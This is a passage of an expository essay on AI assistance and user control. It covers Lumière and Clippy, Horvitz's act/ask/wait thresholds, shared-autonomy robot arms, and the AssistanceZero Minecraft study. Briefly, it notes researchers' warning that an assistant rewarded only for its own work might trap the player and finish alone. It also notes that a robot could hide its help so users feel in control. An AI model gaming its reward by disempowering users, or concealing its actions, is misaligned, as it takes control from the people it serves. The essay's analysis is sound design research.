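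The new MCAS software follows fixed limits that pilots can learn in advance, as Shneiderman would prefer. It still does not infer what the pilots want or why they are resisting. It also has a simple check for unreliable data, which compares two sensors. When they conflict, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so the pilots fly without MCAS.

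## Microsoft's Office Assistant and the choice to act, ask or wait

MCAS was not designed to infer why pilots kept opposing it. Interface researchers had worked on that kind of inference, in a much safer setting, long before the MAX flew. In 1993, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research began the Lumière project, which used people's clicks and keystrokes to estimate what they were trying to do in a spreadsheet and whether they wanted help. A descendant of Lumière went on sale in January 1997 as the Office Assistant. Its default character was an animated paperclip, soon known as Clippy, that many users came to hate.

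### Guessing what a spreadsheet user needs

The project began with people playing the part of the software, as Horvitz, Breese and colleagues explain in *The Lumière Project* (1998). Volunteers with different levels of skill worked through tasks in Excel while Excel experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The volunteers believed that an experimental help system was tracking them. The experts did not know what the tasks were, so they had to guess from what they saw.

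The experts could often work out what a volunteer was trying to do, but it was hard and they were rarely sure. When they guessed wrong, volunteers took the bad advice seriously and started trying out the features it described. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed right and gave more advice along the same lines. With practice they learned to hold back, to offer advice in small steps and to begin with "if you are trying to do x". Any machine that learns from behavior could make the same mistake, because its suggestions change the behavior it is learning from.

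Horvitz and colleagues built the experts' clues into a Bayesian model. The clues included opening one menu after another, undoing a command, pausing after a burst of activity and doing something the long way when a shortcut existed. A user who pauses may be stuck or just distracted, but a pause right after a search through several menus is better evidence that she is stuck. The model gave older actions less weight. It covered about 40 kinds of problem in Excel, and the prototype recorded which tasks each user had mastered.

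Lumière's designers distinguished a user's *goals*, the tasks she is working on, from her *needs*, the information or automatic help that would make those tasks easier. The prototype estimated the probability of each need and the probability that she would welcome help at that moment. It opened a small window with a suggestion only if the second probability passed a threshold she had set, which she could change with a "volume control" in the window. If she ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the prototype did not offer help again until its best guess about her needs had changed.

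### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant covered many more possible user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each Office program, but its models were shallower. It kept no record of a user's skills, considered only her last few actions, and ignored even those when she typed a question. Microsoft also left out the estimate of whether she would welcome help, so the Bayesian part of the Assistant responded only when she asked for help. Horvitz played down the product's intelligence at the time. Salon (1997) reported that it used the keywords in a user's question to guess what she was asking about.

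The unrequested tips came from a different mechanism. On his web page about the *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz writes that the Office team added a fairly simple set of rules for making the character appear, and that his group worried it would distract people. The most notorious rule applied when a user opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. The paperclip then displayed a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter. Users who accepted its help got a complicated series of options that mostly went unused. In his memoir *Hardcore Software*, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, calls this rule the feature's real mistake.

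Lumière's distinction between goals and needs explains what was wrong with the Office Assistant's offer of help when a user typed "Dear". The word is excellent evidence that someone is writing a letter, but it gives little reason to think she wants help with it.

Sinofsky recalls that a Microsoft researcher later told *The Economist* that the Assistant failed because it used too little of the Bayesian technology. Sinofsky disagrees, and thinks the technology was inadequate at the time because Office had too many commands for anyone to guess reliably what a user needed next. But he describes the Bayesian methods as though they helped decide when the paperclip appeared, and the 1998 paper states that the product did not use them for that. The paperclip's failure is therefore weak evidence against Lumière's way of timing help, but the paper also reports no trial in which users preferred the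 prototype.

Bad timing was only part of the reason users disliked the Office Assistant. Luke Swartz studied users' reactions for his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, and found that an assistant's label, appearance and manners all affected them. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes him calling the character "almost a textbook case of what not to do". Clifford Nass, whose research on how people treat computers socially had inspired the feature, also blamed its manners. BBC Science Focus's *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant* quotes him as saying that a person who behaved like Clippy would naturally attract hatred and scorn.

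Microsoft had tested the Assistant heavily, and Sinofsky remembers that people who tried it often praised it. A test session can more easily show how someone reacts to the first interruption than to the hundredth. Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would ship with the Assistant turned off by default.

### Shneiderman against Maes

Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes at a conference on intelligent interfaces the month the Office Assistant went on sale, and they debated again in March. The published excerpts, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), show more agreement than the title suggests.

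Maes wanted software that would learn a user's interests and act on them while the user did something else. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. Its owner might tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and wait until the end of a two-month period before lowering the price. She argued mainly that people were running out of attention. A computer used to hold only files its owner had put there, but the web was vast and disorganized, and it changed every day. Nobody could keep track of it with sliders and buttons, however well a designer arranged them. She added that some jobs are not worth doing oneself even with perfect tools. For example, she still wouldn't repair her car's engine if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

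Shneiderman, who had spoken first, made his case with demonstrations. One plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials had taken to decide on their treatment, which was supposed to be no more than 25. Some of the points formed unexpected lines, which his team at first took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed a group of young people whom police had brought in for drug possession on the same day and whose cases officials had processed together. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person would notice at a glance. He also thought that talk of intelligent agents let people blame the computer for decisions for which its programmers or operators were responsible.

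Each argument is strongest for the users and tasks its proponent had in mind, as Maes pointed out. Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organized data, and hers were untrained people on the web. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said that she worked on problems where a mistake, such as recommending an unwanted web page, did little harm. Shneiderman said that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, and that they will switch off automation they cannot predict.

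Each accepted part of the other's case. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, since users would still need a good interface for everything the agent did not do. She agreed that users must understand their agents, be able to bypass them and take responsibility for the agents' actions. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its user. He accepted adaptation below the surface, as when a car engine adjusts to the temperature, so long as the driver can still predict what pressing the pedal will do.

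Shneiderman's own camera showed how hard it can be to keep adaptation below the surface of an interface. During the second debate, Maes suggested that its autofocus was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat, who was photographing the event with the camera, did not know that it focused on whatever was in the center of the frame, so most of his pictures had a sharp background poster and blurred speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it without knowing how, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving too little feedback.

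### Horvitz's threshold

Horvitz thought that researchers should combine the two approaches. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out how software and its user can each take the initiative. Mutlu still taught it as the foundational framework for software that acts unprompted in a 2026 course on interaction design.

His test case was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's email program. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something or see her calendar. It could then open an appointment form with the details filled in, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing. It had learned to estimate this probability from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

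Suppose that the form is worth 2 to her if she wants it and costs her 3 if she doesn't, because she has to close it and find her place again. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants the form, then opening it is worth

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

which is above 0 only if p is greater than 0.6. The general threshold is

p* = cost / (cost + benefit).

Horvitz derives this from four utilities, one for each combination of whether the system acts and whether the user wants it to. The cost is how much worse acting is than doing nothing when she does not want the action, and the benefit is how much better it is when she does. Both depend on the situation. If she is deep in other work, the cost of an interruption might be 8, and the threshold would rise to 0.8. If she is in a great hurry, the benefit of the form might be 6, and the threshold would fall to 1/3.

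LookOut could also ask. Suppose that a question costs her 0.5 in bother whatever the answer is. Asking is then worth 2p − 0.5.

| Probability that she wants the form | Do nothing | Ask | Open the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

LookOut should therefore wait if p is below 0.25, ask if it is between 0.25 and about 0.83, and act if it is higher. Asking helps most at 0.6, where acting and waiting are equally good. If the penalty for asking were more than 1.2, asking would never be the best choice.

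By these numbers, the paperclip should not have offered to help with the letter. The offer was a question, so it did less harm than an unwanted action would have. But if only one letter writer in ten wanted help, each question would still have lost 0.3 on average, and these losses would have added up over many letters.

Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less harmful. If LookOut could not tell which day a message referred to, it showed the most relevant week and let the user choose. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people took longer to be ready for it. Users could specify how good or bad each outcome would be, or set just the two thresholds.

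Users could also click an icon to call LookOut directly. LookOut treated that click as a command, but it treated some other actions as evidence. When a user opened her calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved the message as an example of one that called for scheduling, and could later use it to improve its guesses.

### What the rule shares with an assistance game

Horvitz's three options match those of the robot in the off-switch game, which can act, defer or switch itself off. If questions were no burden to the user and the user always answered correctly, asking would be worth 2p. That is never less than 0 or 5p − 3, so LookOut would never do worse by asking, just as the robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human. The thresholds for asking appear once questions burden the user. LookOut, an email program, chose actions by their expected value under uncertainty about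 the user's goal seventeen years before the off-switch paper.

But the rule applies to one decision at a time. Suppose that p is 0.2 and that ten similar messages are on the way, all of which the user will want handled the same way. Under the rule, LookOut would not ask, because a question about the first message is worth −0.1. Yet her answer would settle what to do with all ten. There is a 0.2 chance that she wants the form every time, which would be worth 20 in total, so asking once is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.5, or 3.5. A robot in an assistance game would ask, because it plans over the whole sequence and includes the value of what it will learn. LookOut did keep learning from its user, but its rule did not include the value of what it could learn by asking.

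The rule also doesn't account for a user who adjusts her behavior to teach the system. Horvitz's p is only an estimate of what she wants, based on what she does. LookOut counted a message as relevant to scheduling only if the user opened her calendar within a set time. A user who knew this might open it promptly for messages she wanted LookOut to handle in future, even when she didn't need to look at it. In the paperclip game, by contrast, the human chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot takes this into account when interpreting them.

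Another difference is that a designer or user entered numbers into LookOut for how good or bad each outcome was, whereas Russell's machine would be uncertain about those values too. If an interruption really lowers a user's utility by 8 but LookOut's figure is 3, LookOut will open the form without asking once p passes about 0.83, when it should keep asking until p reaches about 0.94.

### Tools or teammates

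LookOut used the same kind of estimate whether it ran with ordinary dialog boxes or with an animated character that spoke its questions and nodded when the user declined. Whether software should infer what a user wants is therefore a separate question from whether it should behave like a companion, although the paperclip's critics had reason to complain about both.

Shneiderman's later writing focuses on the idea of software as a companion. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) predicts that successful technologies will be "supertools and active appliances" instead of teammates, partners and collaborators. He notes that tutoring programs with chatty humanlike characters gave way to online courses in which students see the gaps in their knowledge and choose their own pace. His models for the future include surgical devices and the control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers. A supertool can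 still make inferences. According to The Next Web (2022), one example in his 2022 book is a music recommender with sliders. The system guesses what a listener will like, and the listener uses the sliders to adjust its recommendations.

In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman rejects the view of Johnson and colleagues, who described computers as "co-active partners" in 2014. In an extract from his book, published in *Hitting the Books*, he discusses another group of researchers, who listed what a machine would need to be a good team player. It would have to be predictable, controllable and able to negotiate with people about goals. They meant the list partly as a warning about how technology can disrupt teamwork. Shneiderman answers that human teammates are very different from computers, and that the teammate metaphor may mislead and disappoint users.

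Much of this dispute is about wording, since a machine that was predictable and controllable would meet Shneiderman's requirements for a tool. A machine that negotiates about goals does differ from a tool, and LookOut did this in a very simple form when it asked about an appointment. The choice of word still matters if it changes whom people hold responsible. Xu's compromise addresses that worry by letting machines collaborate while people keep the final say, so the metaphor can stay.

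### Suggestions that users can edit

Jeffrey Heer of the University of Washington looked for a design that would avoid the weaknesses of both automation and user control. His 2018 talk *Agency + Automation*, which preceded a 2019 paper called *Agency plus automation*, lists these weaknesses. Automated methods may be inaccurate, and people who rely on them may stop thinking critically and lose their expertise. But people in full control make mistakes, struggle with large amounts of data and give too much weight to the part they are looking at. Their intentions can also be ambiguous.

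According to Matuschak's notes on the paper, Heer's solution is a shared representation. The machine suggests actions in the same form as the user's own, so she can accept, change or ignore a suggestion, and the machine can interpret her actions in the same terms. Suppose she is cleaning up a table with first and last names in one column. The machine might suggest "split this column at the space". She could change "space" to "comma" before running it, and the machine would get more information from her correction than from a refusal. Shneiderman praises Heer's examples, which cover data cleaning, data visualization and translation, as automation that supports human control.

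By Horvitz's formula, this can work even when the machine guesses badly. If an unwanted suggestion at the side of the screen lowers the user's utility by only 0.1, and a good one still raises it by 2, the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.05. Suggestions are then worth making even if most are wrong. A partly right suggestion also helps, since the user can fix the rest.

But the loss stays small only if she can recognize a bad suggestion. A translator who accepts a fluent but inaccurate sentence loses much more than 0.1, and she is more likely to accept one if the machine's usual accuracy has led her to stop checking. The design also works only if she has time to look. A proposed edit to a table can wait until she is ready, but a machine helping her move something has to respond while she is moving it.

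## Shared control of robot arms and the feeling of being in control

A person who cannot use her own arms may be able to steer a robot arm with a joystick. The robot's hand can move in three directions and turn about three axes, but a simple joystick controls only two of these six motions at a time, so she has to keep switching modes to reach for a cup. *Shared autonomy* combines her commands with the machine's own. The robot estimates what she is reaching for and helps her steer toward it. Each push of the joystick is both a command and evidence of her goal, so these arms test both research programs by showing whether it helps people when a machine infers their goal, and whether they still feel in control.

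### Blending two commands

A common method is to average the two commands:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command.

The number α (alpha) sets the robot's share of the steering. At α = 0 the user steers alone, and at α = 1 the robot does. Suppose the user pushes the joystick straight ahead, which commands 10 centimeters per second forward. The robot calculates that the cup is ahead and to the right, and commands 8 centimeters per second forward and 6 to the right.

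| α | Forward (cm/s) | Right (cm/s) | Angle between her command and the arm's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 9° |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 18° |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 28° |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 37° |

If she had pushed toward the cup herself, the commands would have matched and the arm would have moved the same way at every α.

Averaging the person's and the robot's commands can go wrong even when both are sensible. If the person steers left around a glass and the robot steers right, an equal blend sends the arm straight into it. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in two of the three methods they tested.

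### Helping before the goal is clear

The robot also needs a goal to steer toward. The usual approach is to predict a single goal and help only once that goal seems likely enough. On a crowded table, this may not happen until the hand has almost reached the object. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) proposed helping with every goal that is still possible. For each movement the arm could make, the robot estimates how much work would remain for each goal, weights these estimates by the goals' probabilities, and favors movements that lower the average.

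Suppose two cups stand 40 centimeters ahead, one 10 centimeters to the left and the other 10 centimeters to the right, and the robot steers at 10 centimeters per second. If each cup has a probability of 0.5, the sideways pulls cancel and the robot steers forward at 9.7 centimeters per second, bringing the hand closer to both. If the user's pushes raise the probability of the left cup to 0.8, the robot also steers left at 1.5 centimeters per second. If the cups are still equally likely when the hand is directly between them, moving toward one would mean moving away from the other, so the robot adds no movement until the user shows which one she wants.

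The robot updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that people usually push in directions that lead efficiently to their goal. It uses only her pushes and not the arm's movement, because the robot caused part of that movement. Otherwise it would become more confident in whatever it had already guessed, as the Lumière experts did when volunteers followed their advice.

Like the hidden-goal assistants of Fern and Tadepalli, this robot treats the person as part of the environment and assumes that she steers as though nobody were helping. It plans as though it were about to learn her goal, so it never asks a question or moves just to find out what she wants. This does little harm when she is constantly giving it evidence of her goal.

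Javdani and colleagues tested the method on ten people with experience in robotics, who used it to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The same people also did these tasks with a blend that predicted one goal. They were faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less, but they felt more in control with the blend and leaned toward it. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the blend) to 7 (prefer the new method), though with so few people this preference could have been due to chance. One user admitted to being a little faster with the new method but disliked the feeling that it had "a mind of its own". The users who liked the new method let the robot do most of the work and nudged it toward the right object, while those who preferred the blend often pushed against the robot.

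People who own such arms generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) therefore recruited 23 able-bodied people to spear one of three bites of food with a fork on a robot arm. The researchers compared direct control, the one-goal blend, help with all the goals, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

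The blend helped little because its predictor's confidence was too low 69 percent of the time and took 29 seconds on average to reach the threshold for helping. By then the user had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downward. Every bite required this, so the robot that helped with all the goals could do it from the start. With that robot, people succeeded more often and finished sooner than with the blend or direct control, and eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes.

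This time people ranked help with all the goals above the blend, even though they felt less in control with it. They seem willing to give up some control over the arm's motion when the help is large enough. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but on average people ranked it below direct control (again, possibly by chance). One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The autonomous arm was a small example of Russell's standard model, since its fixed objective was to get a bite, regardless of which bite the person wanted.

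### When the robot has the right goal

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured the *sense of agency*, a person's experience of causing what happens. They gave the robot the goal in advance so that it wouldn't annoy participants by reaching for the wrong thing. Twenty-four people guided a robot arm to a can of tomato paste with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, without knowing which setting they had. After each of these trials they rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw", on a five-point scale.

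As α rose, the arm's path tended to get shorter, but people's sense of agency fell, even though the robot was always heading for the right place. Across 120 trials, the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the path was less efficient. However, this correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. In some trials with a high α, the path was close to the shortest possible and the person still rated her agency above neutral.

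Collier and colleagues draw an explanation from cognitive science. People compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and they feel less in control when they notice a difference. In the example with the cup, the difference is the angle in the last column of the table. The average angle was larger in trials where people gave low ratings, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a robot that reached for things the way its user does could help her more without making her feel less in control.

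In a second experiment, the same people set α themselves with a dial while picking up a bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and in two thirds of the trials the setting did not change during the trial. The average α was about 0.5 in 54 percent of the 192 trials, but this may not mean that most people like to share the steering equally, since Collier and colleagues accept that the starting value may have biased the results. They also suspect that adjusting a dial while steering was too much work.

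### Dividing control instead of averaging it

The blending formula treats control as a fixed quantity, so any share given to the robot is taken from the user. Shneiderman rejects this assumption in his two-dimensional framework. The loss of agency in the dial study therefore counts against blending more than against his claim that high automation and high human control can go together. Designs that divide the work in other ways are a better test of that claim.

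One way to share control is to take turns. Zhou and colleagues connected a joystick to a robot controlled by a general-purpose AI model trained on large collections of robot data. In their "takeover" method, the robot steers alone until the user moves the joystick, and then she has complete control of the steering until she lets go. Thirteen people tried it on a real arm, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup while they watched through a webcam. The robot alone succeeded 8 percent of the time and people alone 35 percent. With takeover, they succeeded 77 percent of the time, and people steered for less than half of the time. Six of the 13 ranked takeover first, and nobody ranked direct control first.

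Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, kept α very low instead. A language model received a description of the scene, proposed goals such as opening an oven or cleaning a plate, and revised the list as the scene changed. The robot inferred the person's goal from her joystick movements. It gave no help until the probability of one goal passed 0.8, and then set α to 0.1 so that she could always override it. If her joystick movements matched none of the goals, the robot returned full control to her. She always opened and closed the gripper herself.

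Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this system to direct control and to two other recent systems, and the twelfth preferred direct control. The system was about as fast and successful as direct control, but people spent less time steering. They complained that one of the other systems "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" and that the other, Zhou and colleagues' SAPS, "often resisted their inputs". Eight of the 12 ranked SAPS last. Each team found that its own system did best on tasks it had chosen, so the rankings deserve less weight than the fact that both favorites let the user easily overrule the robot.

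People can also decide in advance how a machine should behave. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, studied this in a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI partner make soup together. They paid 116 people a bonus for each dish. Each person played with three versions of the partner:

- an adjustable one, which the player could encourage or discourage from delivering dishes and from putting onions in the pot;
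- one that displayed similar settings but did not let the player change them;
- one with hidden settings.

With score held statistically constant, players found the adjustable partner more effective and more enjoyable than the one with fixed settings, though no more predictable. They were also most likely to choose it for a final round. In three of the five kitchens, players favored settings that made the partner specialize in one job, although other settings scored as well or better. They seem to have cared about knowing what the partner would do as well as the number of dishes.

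Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using different household robots. Their statistical model puts the sense of agency at 3.4 out of 5 for a robot that the user drives by remote control, and 2.5 for one that learns from the user's demonstrations and then acts by itself. It drops to 1.5 for a robot that acts by itself on its manufacturer's program, and to about 1.4 for one that a hired operator drives. The last robot has no autonomy, so people minded control by outsiders more than autonomy. The robot that learns from demonstrations is the closest of the four to Russell's proposal. Its fairly high rating is encouraging for that proposal, but respondents were judging a description in which the robot follows their preferences and lets them take over. For risky tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly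 preferred to drive the robot themselves.

Better displays can make people more willing to let a robot steer. Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, gave 27 people headsets that could overlay images on the real scene. People who saw both the robot's inferred goal and its planned path found the robot more predictable and left the controls alone 58 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people who saw neither. Seeing only the goal made no significant difference. This supports Shneiderman's emphasis on predictable machines and suggests that users need to know how a machine will move as well as where it is going.

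These studies are small, and most of the participants were able-bodied. Zhou and colleagues also tested a man with quadriplegia who was an expert at controlling robots. He was about 16 percent faster with shared control on the real arm and succeeded equally often, but he ranked direct control first. He had no training with the shared methods, and practice may matter. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), shared autonomy was faster than direct control by the last day of the study and scored higher on usability. *AssistDLO* (2026), a study of robots that handle flexible objects such as cables, found that novices liked help with the movement itself, while experts preferred visual aids that left the steering to them. A robot arm can evidently combine high automation with high control, but a design that achieves this for a beginner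 may feel like interference to an expert.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Most of these studies asked people how much control they felt they had. People may have more or less actual control than they feel, where actual control is how far they could determine, change and reverse what the arm did.

With α at 1 in the tomato-paste experiment, the arm moved only while the person was pushing the joystick, so she could stop it at any time, but her pushes had no effect on its direction. If she pushed the way the arm was already going, she might still have felt that she was steering it.

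In the feeding study, the robot that helped with all the goals sometimes had a bite's position slightly wrong, and it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. Yet Javdani and colleagues found that people who shared control did not blame the algorithm for mistakes such as poor alignment. When the fully autonomous arm missed, five of the eight people affected did blame it. Sharing control may have made people feel responsible for errors they could not easily prevent. Shneiderman wants people to remain responsible for what their machines do, but that is fair only if they have enough actual control.

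People can also have more control than they feel they have. A person who commands every movement of the fork herself often misses the food. With help from the robot, she commands less of the motion but gets the bite she wants more often. If control means the ability to bring about a chosen outcome, which is roughly what the measure called empowerment captures, the help has given her more control even though she feels she has less.

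A designer who wanted only to make users feel in control could do so by hiding the robot's help. Most of Collier and colleagues' participants judged two settings of α to be equal when they differed by 0.1, so a robot could nudge the arm slightly without their noticing. But this illusion of control might not last after a visible failure. In the cooking game, players rated any partner lower if they thought it had ignored its settings. Their ratings of how effective and enjoyable the partner was fell further when they had chosen the settings themselves.

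### Control as a preference

A defender of Russell's program can reply that if people want control even when it slows them down, that is one of the preferences the machine should respect. Javdani and colleagues had already built a crude version of this into their 2015 robot, whose calculations penalized departures from the user's command. After seeing the results, they suggested changing the calculations to avoid whatever users disliked, and learning a separate version for each user.

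Here is how that could work, with invented numbers. Suppose that reaching a cup takes 40 − 20α seconds, that each second lowers the user's utility by 1, and that giving up control lowers it by wα², where w is how much she cares about steering. Her utility is then

−40 + 20α − wα²,

which is highest at α = 10/w, as long as w is at least 10. Someone with w = 10 should let the robot do all the steering, and someone with w = 50 should have α at 0.2. In an assistance game, w would be part of θ, and the robot would have to learn it.

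Learning w from the joystick would be difficult. A user who pushes against the arm may want a different cup, or she may want this cup and prefer to steer the arm herself. In the grasping study, one user who preferred the blend sometimes pushed against movements that led to the object he or she wanted. A robot that left w out of its model could take such pushes as evidence for another object and start steering toward it. Milli and colleagues found this problem when a robot's model lacked a feature that people cared about. A dial would give clearer evidence, but a robot that interpreted an untouched dial as a preference for α = 0.5 might be learning only the designer's default setting.

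The reply also has to specify whether the user wants to feel in control or to be in control. If θ covers only the feeling, the robot might do best by concealing its help. If θ covers actual control, the user's reward has to depend on what she could have done as well as on what happened. The reward in the 2016 assistance game depends on the state and both players' actions, so it can penalize a robot for overriding a push, but not so easily for being set to override a push she never made. Designers could address this by making her power to override part of the state, for example as a switch whose position the game records.

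Even then, the robot would leave her in control only as far as it estimated that she valued control. If w were 50 but the robot estimated it at 10, the robot would do all the steering and her utility would be −70, compared with −40 without any help. A takeover joystick, like a switch that cuts the power, does not depend on such an estimate. Designers can combine such a guarantee with inference, as Fu and colleagues did with their fixed limit on α.

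## The Minecraft building assistant and its extension to language models

The robot arms had only a few goals to choose between, such as two cups or three bites of food. Assistance games also had fewer than 20 possible goals until Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built one with more than 10^400 in *AssistanceZero* (2025). In their game, an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like.

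### A house that only the player can see

The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, the player and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The player sees a translucent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant sees only the grid and the player's actions. The blueprint corresponds to θ in the paperclip game. When either the player or the assistant places or breaks a block, both receive a reward of 1 if the change brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 if it takes the structure further away.

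Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a common kind of reinforcement learning that makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. The assistant built almost nothing. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant that picks at random among the nine solid types will be right at most one time in nine, so it loses about 0.8 per block on average. Doing nothing earns 0, so the assistant learned to stop building before it learned to interpret the player. The reward was also very noisy because it included whatever the player earned or lost.

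To reduce the noise, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. With this and an extra incentive to place the right blocks, it built 7 percent of the house. But they warn that such an assistant could be dangerous, because it might earn more by preventing the player from acting and then doing the work itself. For example, it would score higher if it walled the player into a corner and finished the house alone than if it shared the job. Under the shared reward, a correct block counts the same whoever places it, so the assistant gains nothing by taking over the player's work.

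### Predicting the player, then planning

AssistanceZero separates working out what the player wants from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through a tree of possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows what each move leads to and who has won at the end. A building assistant knows neither the player's next action nor which blocks are correct. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave it a neural network that takes in the history of the game and produces four things:

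- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house;
- the probability of each action the player might take next;
- a first guess at which of the assistant's own actions are worth considering;
- an estimate of the reward still to come.

The search picks an action for the assistant, draws an action for the player from the predicted probabilities, and computes the resulting grid. It scores that step by its average reward over the houses the player might have in mind. It repeats this process until it reaches a situation it has not yet explored, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward. After many runs, the assistant favors the action that the search tried most often. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the real blueprint and the player's actual actions.

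With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house. It did equally well when the researchers turned the search off after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game. A version without memory did not help the player, which makes sense because her past actions are the main evidence of what she is building.

### Eighteen recordings of five people

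The assistant needs far more practice than real players could give it, so it trains with a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses. In half of the sessions they worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers used the recordings to compare several human models, partly by how much of a house each could finish alone:

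| Human model | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing player was much too efficient, and assistants trained with such players performed worst when paired with other human models. The imitator predicted individual actions well, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind human players. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model that combined imitation with planning.

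This player stays the same while the assistant trains, as in the hidden-goal models that preceded the 2016 game. It doesn't work out new ways to teach the assistant, though it may reproduce any teaching that occurred in the sessions with a helper.

### Results with simulated and real players

| Assistant | Player's building actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90% | – |
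| Predicts the player's next action, like code autocomplete | 240 | 90% | 2% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 90% | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 93% | 26% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The participants did not know which helper they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

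The imitating assistant was a weak baseline because its only examples of expert help came from nine recorded sessions. AssistanceZero learned from a huge number of simulated games in which the computer had the blueprint. The comparison therefore shows that training with a good model of human behavior can make up for a shortage of examples. The researchers left out the full method behind today's chatbots because it was hard to apply to Minecraft, so the results don't show that assistance games work better than that method.

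Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it builds the walls too tall. When the player breaks one block from the top, the assistant infers the right height and breaks the other extra blocks, because it treats her action as evidence about the whole wall rather than a command to remove one block.

It could also be wrong, because she might only want a gap in the wall. Suppose the row has eight other blocks. Breaking them saves her eight actions if the wall is too tall, but she needs eight to put them back if it isn't. By Horvitz's threshold, the assistant should break the row only if the probability that the wall is too tall is above 8/(8 + 8), or 0.5. If she could restore the row with one press of an undo button, the threshold would fall to 1/(8 + 1), or about 0.11. Shneiderman recommends reversible actions for the user's sake, but they also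 let a machine act on much weaker evidence.

### What a count of blocks leaves out

Fewer actions and a good helpfulness rating reasonably suggest that an assistant is useful. A human-centered evaluation would also test whether players could predict the assistant's next move, see what it had inferred they were building, and reverse what it had done. In the Minecraft game, the player can break anything the assistant builds, but the assistant can put it back. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) requires that the human have the final say, but no rule in the game guarantees this. The player has the final say only if the assistant correctly infers what she wants from her correction.

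The network already predicts a block type for every cell, so it would be easy for the game to show these predictions as translucent blocks before the assistant places real ones. The player could then reject a roof before the assistant built it, which would be better evidence of what she wants than a broken block.

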